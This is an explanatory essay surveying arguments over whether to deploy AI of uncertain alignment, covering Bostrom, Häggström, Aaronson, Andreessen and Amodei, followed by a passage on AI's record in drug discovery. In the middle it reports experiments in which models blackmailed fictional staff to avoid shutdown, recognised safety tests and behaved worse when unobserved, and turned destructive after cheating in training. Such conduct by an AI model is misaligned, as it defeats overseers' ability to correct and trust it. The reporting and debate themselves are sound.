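# Arguments that deploying AI of uncertain alignment is worth the catastrophic risk

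## The decision and the argument for going ahead

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. A system at roughly the human level is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far above it is called a superintelligence. Such a system might cure diseases that have always killed people, but it might also escape human control and kill everyone. Nobody can yet predict which a given system would do, so someone will have to choose between launching it despite the uncertainty, waiting until it is safer, and abandoning it.

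Some philosophers, economists and AI developers accept that AI of uncertain alignment is dangerous but hold that deploying it can still be right, because people also die during a delay. Many others who take the danger seriously think that even a one-in-ten chance of human extinction rules out deployment. The fullest recent statement of the case for going ahead is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). It shocked some of his readers, who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of extinction.

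### Terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its makers and users intend. Its alignment is *uncertain* if nobody can show that it will. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to take resources from people and resist correction, even if it isn't hostile.

Testing does not remove the uncertainty. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet in use, and that a system that can recognise a test can behave well or hide its abilities during it. He also points out that developers have already released systems despite recorded doubts. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though it wrote in its 2023 technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable"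 of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the question needed more research.

A *launch* is the full deployment of an advanced AI system, which the models treat as one event on one date. Bostrom concedes that the real process may be a long run of partial releases, but he thinks the basic tradeoff still holds. It probably does, but a limit on acceptable risk only makes sense if it covers the whole process. Suppose a developer finds a 2% chance of killing everyone acceptable and applies that limit to each new model separately. Häggström warns that the risks accumulate, and if they are independent, 35 such releases leave humanity more likely dead than alive.

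The *catastrophe probability*, or *p*, is the chance that a launch kills everyone. It is smaller than the chance that the system is misaligned, since a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. The *tolerable risk* is the highest *p* at which launching is still the better choice under a given model or moral view. *Existential risk* is broader, covering both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive in permanent subjection would be an existential catastrophe but would not count towards *p*.

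The dispute involves two moral views. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which here means mostly people already alive. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count too, even if our choice decides whether they ever exist. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that *p* could be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would then have the same *p* as the certain death of one person in ten. In the second case, more than seven billion people live on and can have descendants, but this makes no difference on a view that counts only the lives of people now alive.

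### The argument in five steps

Stripped of its mathematics, the case for going ahead runs as follows.

1. The world without advanced AI is itself deadly.
2. Advanced AI could greatly reduce that harm.
3. Waiting costs lives and buys only limited safety.
4. The interests of people now alive should weigh heavily in the choice.
5. So a substantial catastrophe probability can be worth accepting.

Hardly anyone disputes the death toll, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Objections to the opening premise are about comparing these deaths with a failed launch. Ordinary deaths are spread over time and new generations follow, whereas a failed launch would leave no later generations. The outlook without a launch could also improve, through ordinary medicine or narrower AI. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing treatment from either source could considerably delay the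 best launch date.

The claim that advanced AI would end most of these deaths is a forecast, and the objections to it are empirical. Bostrom expects AI just short of the human level to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. In his models, however, mortality drops as soon as a launch succeeds. A defender of the forecast needs to explain why superintelligence could avoid these delays when its immediate predecessors could not.

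The premise about waiting depends on how far another year of safety work would lower *p*, which nobody has measured. The sixty-two million people who die each year are a little under 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. By a crude count of expected lives, a year's wait would therefore save as many people as it loses if it lowered *p* by about 0.8 percentage points. (This count favors launching, because it assumes that success would stop all deaths at once.) Anyone who thinks a year of work would lower *p* by more than that has a reason to reject the premise, at least for that year.

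The objections to counting only people now alive are moral. The obvious one is that extinction also prevents the existence of everybody who might have lived later. One can also accept that only living people count but deny that their interests consist only of years of good life. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that a calculation confined to the well-being of the living omits this preference. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand. He offers no survey, and the answers would probably depend a good deal on the wording of the question, but if he is right, the argument does not reflect the preferences of the people on whose behalf it is made.

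Someone can also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. They may think that the probability is too uncertain to use in a calculation, that an irreversible step needs more than a favourable average to justify it, or that nobody is entitled to expose billions of people to such a risk without their consent. People who accept the conclusion mean very different numbers by "substantial". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, gave 2% as his own limit and called it his "Faust parameter". Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch raises average life expectancy at any *p* below 97%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Aaronson's is a personal judgement about humanity's prospects, while the 97% concerns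 only the expected lifespan of people now alive and assumes that success would give them about 1,400 more years.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Much of the public argument is over which analogy fits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an author of a standard AI textbook, has for years compared AI development to Russian roulette. At a press event in April 2024, described in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* by the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, he objected to companies playing it with the whole human race "for private gain". He repeated the charge at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he called it a total dereliction of duty for governments to allow this. The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy think the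 odds are worse than in Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), they compare even the safer kinds of AI to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They see no hurry to develop superintelligence and want a pause.

A Russian roulette player is in good health and loses nothing that matters by putting the gun down, so he has no good reason to play. Anyone who compares deploying AI to Russian roulette therefore assumes that we are safe without deploying it, or at least that nothing urgent depends on doing so.

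Bostrom rejects this assumption. He replaces the roulette player with a patient who has advanced heart disease and is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives him many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much he values distant years compared with near ones, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

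The literature on existential risk distinguishes state risk from transition risk, and the medical example has both. *State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, like the risk from untreated heart disease. *Transition risk*, which Bostrom earlier called step risk, is incurred once, in passing from one condition to another, like the risk from the operation. Roulette has transition risk but no state risk, which is why the choice looks so easy.

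The baseline alone is enough to justify very high risks in Bostrom's simplest model, where going ahead is worthwhile at any chance of death below 97%. Even Hunt and Yampolskiy's revolver, with five live rounds in six chambers and an 83% chance of death, would pass that test if a surviving player gained 1,400 years. This would not persuade Hunt and Yampolskiy, because they also believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling an AI that improves itself. They argue that control requires people to explain and predict the system's choices and to verify both, and that people could not predict the choices of something much cleverer without being equally clever. But being unable to predict a system's steps does not by itself mean being unable to predict where they lead. Someone can be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without foreseeing any of its moves. If Hunt and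 Yampolskiy are right, though, *p* stays high however long the world waits.

The surgery analogy has other weaknesses. Bostrom's patient has months to live, while the average person in his models has forty years. The analogy roughly fits someone who is eighty or has a fatal illness, but a healthy twenty-year-old is more like a patient with a slow condition, who would normally be told to wait for the technique to improve. It is also unclear whether the patient is each living person or humanity as a whole. Every living person will die, but humanity is not known to have a fatal illness. Risking the whole species to treat its present members is attractive only to someone who already gives those members great weight, so in this respect the analogy presupposes the fourth premise and cannot support it.

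A patient also normally decides for himself whether to have an operation. A surgeon who operates without asking him does something wrong, even if the operation is in his interest. Russell makes a similar objection in his version of the roulette image, where companies hold the gun to other people's heads and keep the winnings. Showing that the baseline is deadly does not answer that objection.

### Never, later, and by whom

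"AI is worth the risk" can mean that launching now is better than never launching, that launching now is better than launching later, or that it is permissible for a particular company to launch. People on both sides of the debate shift between these meanings.

Never launching is the weakest of the alternatives, because few people defend it. Bostrom thinks even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Someone who wants a twenty-year pause can agree, without weakening their case, that launching now would be better than never launching.

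If a system has an even chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that chance by a tenth each year, then in Bostrom's basic timing model launching at once is better than never launching, but waiting a little over nine years is better still. The case for launching now rather than later therefore depends mostly on the claim that waiting adds little safety, which the case for launching now rather than never doesn't need.

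Bostrom does not claim to have answered the further question of whether a company may launch. He notes that nobody can simply set the timing of AI, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that an overall verdict would also depend on important factors he has not covered. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown the reckless message that readers will take from the paper. That is harsh, since Bostrom states the limits of his analysis several times, but the abstract opens with the surgery analogy and attaches no condition to it. The working paper also calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, a central claim that the forum version calls "plausible".

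Häggström compares a company releasing a dangerous AI model to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Häggström admits that AI has far more to offer than five minutes, but it also puts eight billion lives at risk instead of a carload, the odds are unknown, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it endangers. He thinks the company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

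A company's willingness to launch is also poor evidence that the gamble is good for everybody else. Bove reports that Russell believes the heads of the leading AI companies would each like to stop but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Binder argues that even without a race, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Better safety techniques could then lead them to launch sooner, so spreading those techniques would not always reduce existential risk.

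## Who defends going ahead, and on what grounds

Several people building advanced AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), more than 350 people signed it. Signing shows that these developers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't explain why they keep building AI.

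Defenders of going ahead give three reasons. Some accept a substantial risk because they think the benefits are worth it. Others think the risk is small. A third group expects somebody to build advanced AI regardless and would prefer that a careful developer do it. Only the first group has to argue that the benefits justify a substantial risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million can favour launching without deciding whether longer lives would justify a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable can support a careful developer while wishing that nobody had invented the technology.

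These defenders would also change their minds for different reasons. Proof that AI systems are hard to control should worry someone who thinks the risk is small. An enforceable worldwide ban would remove the excuse that others will build AI anyway. Bostrom could accept both the proof and the ban and still want to launch.

### Accepting a substantial risk

Bostrom is the clearest case. He argues from the interests of people now alive, as does the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. Aaronson had expressed the trade as a single number three years before Bostrom's paper, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. His blog post *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) defines the "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those have answers. He wrote that his own "might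 be as high as 0.02".

The Faust parameter is a kind of tolerable risk, but it covers every existential catastrophe, not only human extinction. The benefit Aaronson weighs against that risk is learning the true quantum theory of gravity, what preceded the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. His definition leaves out cures and longer lives, so he might accept a higher risk for everything that advanced AI could bring. Even so, 2% is a large risk, because in a world of eight billion people a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about as many people as die of ordinary causes in two and a half years.

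In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2%, which some readers had taken for a forecast, was only the risk he would accept. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity", and also put it at around 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research, though with "extreme caution".

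The estimate is low partly because of how he phrased the question. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, whether from nuclear war, climate change or something else. He also expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, because it would be involved in everything. If the question had been whether AI would contribute to a catastrophe, his estimate would have been much higher.

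Aaronson's probability for an existential catastrophe of any kind caused by AI must be at least as high as his 2% for extinction, and 2% is already the most he would accept for the sake of knowledge. His case for proceeding therefore has to rest largely on the chance that AI rescues humanity from its other problems. One reader commented under the first post that nobody could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe below 30%, which would make Aaronson's position inconsistent. The reader didn't argue for the 30% but was right to dispute the estimate, because that is what remains to be settled once someone has named a limit. The Texas Orator cites a study in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Someone who believed that figure and shared Aaronson's limit would decide against going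 ahead, at least if knowledge were the only benefit.

Altman once spoke as if he accepted a far higher risk. In June 2015 he told a technology conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he did not appear to be joking. He then announced that he had just funded a venture in AI safety research, which the article identifies as OpenAI.

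In Altman's offhand remark from 2015, "probably" literally means more than 50%, although "the end of the world" could mean several things. It would be unfair to treat the remark as his considered view. It is also hardly an argument, because he never claimed that the benefit he named, good companies until the world ends, was large enough to justify the danger, and it plainly would not be.

### Thinking the risk is small

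The venture capitalist and Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen is the best-known defender of going ahead who mostly denies the danger. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes AI as something people own and control "like any other technology". He called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire, *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). His reason was that AI has no goals and will not "come alive" (reported in Shin, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, 2023). If he is right, there is almost no risk of misalignment to weigh against the benefits.

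Four months later, Andreessen added a moral charge in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He expects AI to deal with scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Bostrom also argues that waiting does harm, but unlike Andreessen, he weighs that harm against the chance that a launch kills everyone. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end", and doubted that anyone was seriously calling for less AI in medicine.

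The columnist's first question is the important one. If holding back a technology that would save lives is murder, releasing one that takes lives can hardly be better. Which is worse in a given case depends on *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and Andreessen can leave *p* out only because he has already decided that it is close to zero. So his argument that delay is murder fails if his argument that AI is safe fails.

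Two other passages in the manifesto are hard to reconcile with accepting any substantial risk of extinction. Andreessen believes more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology created, citing examples such as vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution for starvation. In each example, people survived long enough to invent the remedy, which nobody could do after an extinction. He also wants the world's population to grow to 50 billion or more and eventually settle other planets. Someone who hopes for all those future people can't easily say that only the living matter, so by his own values an extinction would be far worse than the deaths caused by a delay.

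General optimism about AI doesn't establish how large the risk is. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told critics in an October 2023 talk that AI is "not the problem but the solution", according to another Fortune article (2023). Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, replied to Andreessen that he too was a techno-optimist, but that people can be optimistic about the long term without ignoring the risks.

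Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) the view that AI will simply do what its trainers ask and has no more reason to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner has. He attributes this view to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. Some of the best evidence against it comes from Anthropic's own experiments, which Amodei cites. When experimenters told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, and other companies' leading models often did the same. Anthropic also found that one version of Claude could tell when it was being tested in some of its safety tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse.

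Critics call such experiments artificial because the researchers build situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He says that in one case, a model that had cheated on tasks in real training environments concluded that it was a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. These examples show that a system can act against its makers' wishes without being alive, which undermines Andreessen's reason for setting the risk near zero. They come nowhere near showing that a future system would kill everyone.

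Aaronson has a better reason for a low estimate. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a system far cleverer than Einstein might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson grants that this is possible but thinks it would be hard to bring about. Education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, and he finds it odd to suppose that a system could master all of moral philosophy and never question its goal of making paperclips. He admits that comparisons with humans may not carry over. Learning about ethics could also be part of the danger. In one of Amodei's examples, an AI takes what it has read about morality to an extreme and decides to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals.

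Aaronson and Andreessen both use nuclear power as a warning against too much caution. Aaronson recalls that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world. He argues that they made nuclear plants ever more expensive, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause today's climate crisis. Andreessen regrets that the United States never built the thousand nuclear plants that President Nixon called for. The example is a good argument against assuming that holding back is always safe, but it is much less useful for deciding how large a risk of extinction to accept, because a country that gives up nuclear power can return to it, and even a terrible reactor accident leaves nearly everyone alive.

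### Expecting AI to come anyway

According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Amodei published the essay on 26 January 2026. He had described the hoped-for benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and the new essay covers the dangers, including misaligned AI, terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment. He denies that misalignment is inevitable or even probable "from first principles", but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

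Neither phrase includes a number, and the remark about good odds covers all the risks in the essay together, so it can't be converted into a value of *p*. A person might call the odds good at 99% or at 75%. If Amodei meant 99%, he would belong with those who think the risk is small. If he meant 75%, he would be accepting a risk more than ten times Aaronson's limit, though not every bad outcome on Amodei's list is an existential catastrophe.

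His main reason for continuing, whatever the number, is that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The method for building it is simple, he argues, so if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thinks democracies could still gain some time by denying those countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them, then use a lead of a few years to build more carefully.

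Suppose a careless developer's launch would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careful developer's launch a 15% chance. If one of them is bound to launch and only the first launch matters, the careful developer lowers the risk by five percentage points by launching first. That would be true even if AI had no benefits, or if the chances were 95% and 90%. Since the reasoning works at any level of risk, it can't show that the risk is worth taking, only that a careful launch is less bad than a careless one.

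This argument also depends on the careful developer not speeding up the race. If an extra competitor leaves everybody less time for safety work, the careful launch might carry a 22% risk, and the world would have been better off if the careful developer had stayed out. Aaronson's friends made this complaint about OpenAI, saying that its partnership with Microsoft had drawn Google into a race and used up time needed for alignment. Even a careful winner would still have to protect the world from whoever came second because, as Amodei concedes, the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices.

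Whether anyone can slow AI depends partly on the people who say that nobody can. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", and the same could be said of the belief that the race is inevitable. In September 2026 he himself called for a more measured pace, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while the US administration refused to slow AI. A government might refuse because it sees no danger or because it fears that a rival will get ahead, and Amodei's argument is only the second. In January he had complained that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied that AI posed any risks.

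Amodei's essay gives all three reasons for going ahead. He promises "a hugely better world" on the other side, says the odds of reaching it are good, and adds that nobody could stop the technology anyway. Each claim may be true, but they don't support one another. If the odds were poor, the impossibility of stopping would not make the gamble worthwhile. To make the full argument, he would have to say how bad the odds could get before he would prefer a world without advanced AI, if the world could choose one.

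Häggström treats Amodei and Bostrom together as accelerationists, but they need different answers. An enforceable agreement to stop would remove Amodei's main reason for continuing, whereas Bostrom would still ask how many people would die while it lasted. Häggström's stronger complaint is about Amodei's claim that people who don't build AI systems every day are badly mistaken about how easily neat theories of AI behaviour fail. Häggström objects that Amodei owes his readers the reasoning behind this claim, not just an appeal to his experience. Amodei does offer some reasoning. He says that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training data and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. But he concedes that, although this makes the classic story of a power-seeking machine less likely, it should make people more worried about dangerous behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

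Amodei also wants to hold off on much stronger restrictions until there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than exists today. That is sensible for dangers that can be detected early, but he thinks training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, some of which may become evident only "when it is too late". For those, the evidence he is waiting for could come only when the catastrophe happens.

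## What advanced AI could do for people alive today

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The "hugely better world" he promises begins with medicine. He guesses that biology and medicine would advance as much in the five to ten years after the system's arrival as people would otherwise have managed in fifty to a hundred.

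He thinks that by then medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most genetic ones, and cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. Doctors could prevent Alzheimer's, though they might not be able to undo existing damage. He thinks most mental illness, including depression and schizophrenia, is probably curable too. He expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. Bostrom's argument depends far more on longer life than on any single cure.

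Amodei admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make his list, but he does give reasons for expecting fast progress. He used to work in biology and thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of capable researchers could make many of them at once.

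Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. We now know which of the many odd things about bacteria was worth pursuing, so CRISPR looks like a tool that lay unused for 25 years. Identifying it in advance might have required time-consuming tests of many others that led nowhere.

### What extra intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in days. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. Researchers also have to run many experiments in sequence, because each builds on the last result. Good data are scarce, and the body's chemistry is so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Existing data can also mislead an AI. Anthropic warns that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, can get an analysis wrong by treating a partial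 genome as complete. For reasons like these, Amodei finds a century of progress in ten years plausible but is very sceptical about a century in one.

Human institutions add further delay, mainly through clinical trials. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of this delay but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. This fits the statistics of trials, which need about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks his forecast could hold if each drug took about a year. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress. He wrote in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that he sees human imperfections and existing laws and institutions as tighter constraints than Amodei does.

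The vaccines are a poor guide to how quickly treatments for ageing could be tested. In a pandemic, enough people in a trial catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. A trial could show within a year or two that a treatment halved the death rate of eighty-year-olds, but finding out whether it let them live to 150 would take seventy years. Amodei concedes that medicine might double the human lifespan within the decade without anybody knowing. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing itself, so that researchers could test treatments without waiting for people to die.

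### Why curing diseases would not be enough

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If a cure for one major disease prevented a quarter of all deaths at every age, everyone would face the risk that people about three years younger face today, so they would live only about three years longer. Someone saved from a heart attack at 85 is still likely to die of something else soon. Preventing nine deaths in ten at every age would add about 27 years. To add the 75 years that Amodei forecasts, medicine would have to prevent more than 99.8% of deaths at every age, if the risk kept doubling as it does now.

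Stopping the doubling, which means treating ageing itself, would be more effective. For example, the thymus, which produces immune cells, shrinks with age, leaving people more vulnerable to many kinds of new infection. A treatment that restored it could prevent several illnesses at once. The 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest model requires much more. People's yearly risk of death would have to stay at about 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, however old they became.

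About one eighty-year-old in twenty dies each year. If ageing stopped completely and their risk stayed at that level, they could expect to live only another twenty years. To live much longer, they would need rejuvenation, meaning the repair of damage that has already built up.

Amodei defends the figure of 150 by pointing out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But much of that gain came from saving children, who had most of their lives ahead of them, and medicine can't repeat it by saving 85-year-olds. In a footnote, Amodei acknowledges the biological difference but says he is willing to trust the trend anyway. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. The rat result shows that a species' lifespan can change, but neither fact shows that a treatment for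 people exists. He also says there is no guarantee that people could ever gain years of life faster than they use them up.

### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows where AI saves time in drug development. The disease scars the lungs and often kills. Drug developers first need a target, which is a molecule in the body that a drug can act on, and then a compound that acts on it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to identify an enzyme called TNIK as a target and to generate a compound that blocks it.

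Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical work. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. The 18-month figure comes from the industry itself, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about it.

AI did much less to shorten the next steps, which needed human volunteers. A phase I trial in 78 healthy people tested the drug's safety and how their bodies handled it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase IIa trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for twelve weeks while they continued their usual medicines. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that by the end, patients on the highest single daily dose could forcefully exhale 98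 mL more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could exhale 20 mL less. A gain of about 80 mL is enough to matter to a patient. But each group had only about eighteen people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

In July 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs, Insilico registered a phase III trial of rentosertib with 320 patients. Such trials take one to four years, and only 25–30% of the drugs that enter them go further, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). If rentosertib succeeds, the FDA must still review it. By Insilico's account, AI has saved 1.5 to 3.5 years of a process that usually takes 10 to 15, all of it before the first human trial.

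AI also speeds up the paperwork. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to document clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. However, ten weeks is less than 2% of a ten-year drug development process.

Avoiding trials that are going to fail would save far more. Some companies now simulate trials on virtual patients, which takes a month or less. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes one of them, BioinvestGPT, which shared forecasts for several prominent trials before their results came out and got five of the first six right. This is promising but proves little, because coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine. In the one it got wrong, BioinvestGPT predicted success for a heart drug that then failed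 to prevent heart attacks and strokes in an expensive late-stage trial.

### Better molecules, uncertain biology

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the drug company Takeda acquired for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) gives the results of two phase III trials. After 16 weeks, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on a standard scale, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo and 16–17% on the approved drug apremilast. Zasocitinib later beat another approved drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison. Takeda expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

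These trials had nearly 3,000 patients, so they show much more convincingly than rentosertib's that the drug works, but they are weaker evidence that AI can discover drugs. Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether that counts as AI discovery. The biological idea also wasn't new, because Sotyktu already acted on the same target.

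A drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the theory of the disease is wrong, and ProMarket argues that AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second. Trial success rates are consistent with this. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, cited by the blogger Dubach, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I, which mostly tests safety, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. In phase II, where a drug first has to show signs of working, the advantage is smaller and less certain. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports, based on limited data, that 45% of drugs from biotech companies built around AI advance from this phase, compared with 29% for the whole industry.

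That difference would be valuable if it lasted. According to KSL, regulators approve about 12% of all drug candidates. Improving phase II by that much while changing nothing else would raise the share to about 19%, which is far short of a tenfold speed-up.

Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Recursion, one of the field's most prominent companies, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs that it worked did not hold up. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug Verge Genomics found with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial. Most drugs fail, so neither case is strong evidence alone, but both should temper confidence that AI already understands disease well enough to choose the right treatments.

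### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

AI has made faster progress in the laboratory. Anthropic asked Claude to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets, and reported success with 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested the designs, although Anthropic published the results itself. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where people can check an answer fairly quickly, such as mathematics. Checking whether a treatment lengthens human life would probably take much longer.

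A bolder claim followed on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei suspected it could be a new way to edit genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of them, which Anthropic narrowed to the twenty most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

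Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. He complained in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had regularly used Claude and shared key unpublished findings with it, and that these might have helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no published work on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. It also noted that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the repeating pattern next to it.

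If Anthropic is right, its agents took less than a day to find something that had occupied a specialist team for years, which is impressive even if the team found it first. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the episode shows much less. Either way, nobody yet knows what the system does or has shown that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Biologists were at a similar point with CRISPR in the 1980s, and turning it into a gene-editing tool took another 25 years. The real test of Amodei's forecast is whether AI can shorten that process.

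### Narrower tools and direct research

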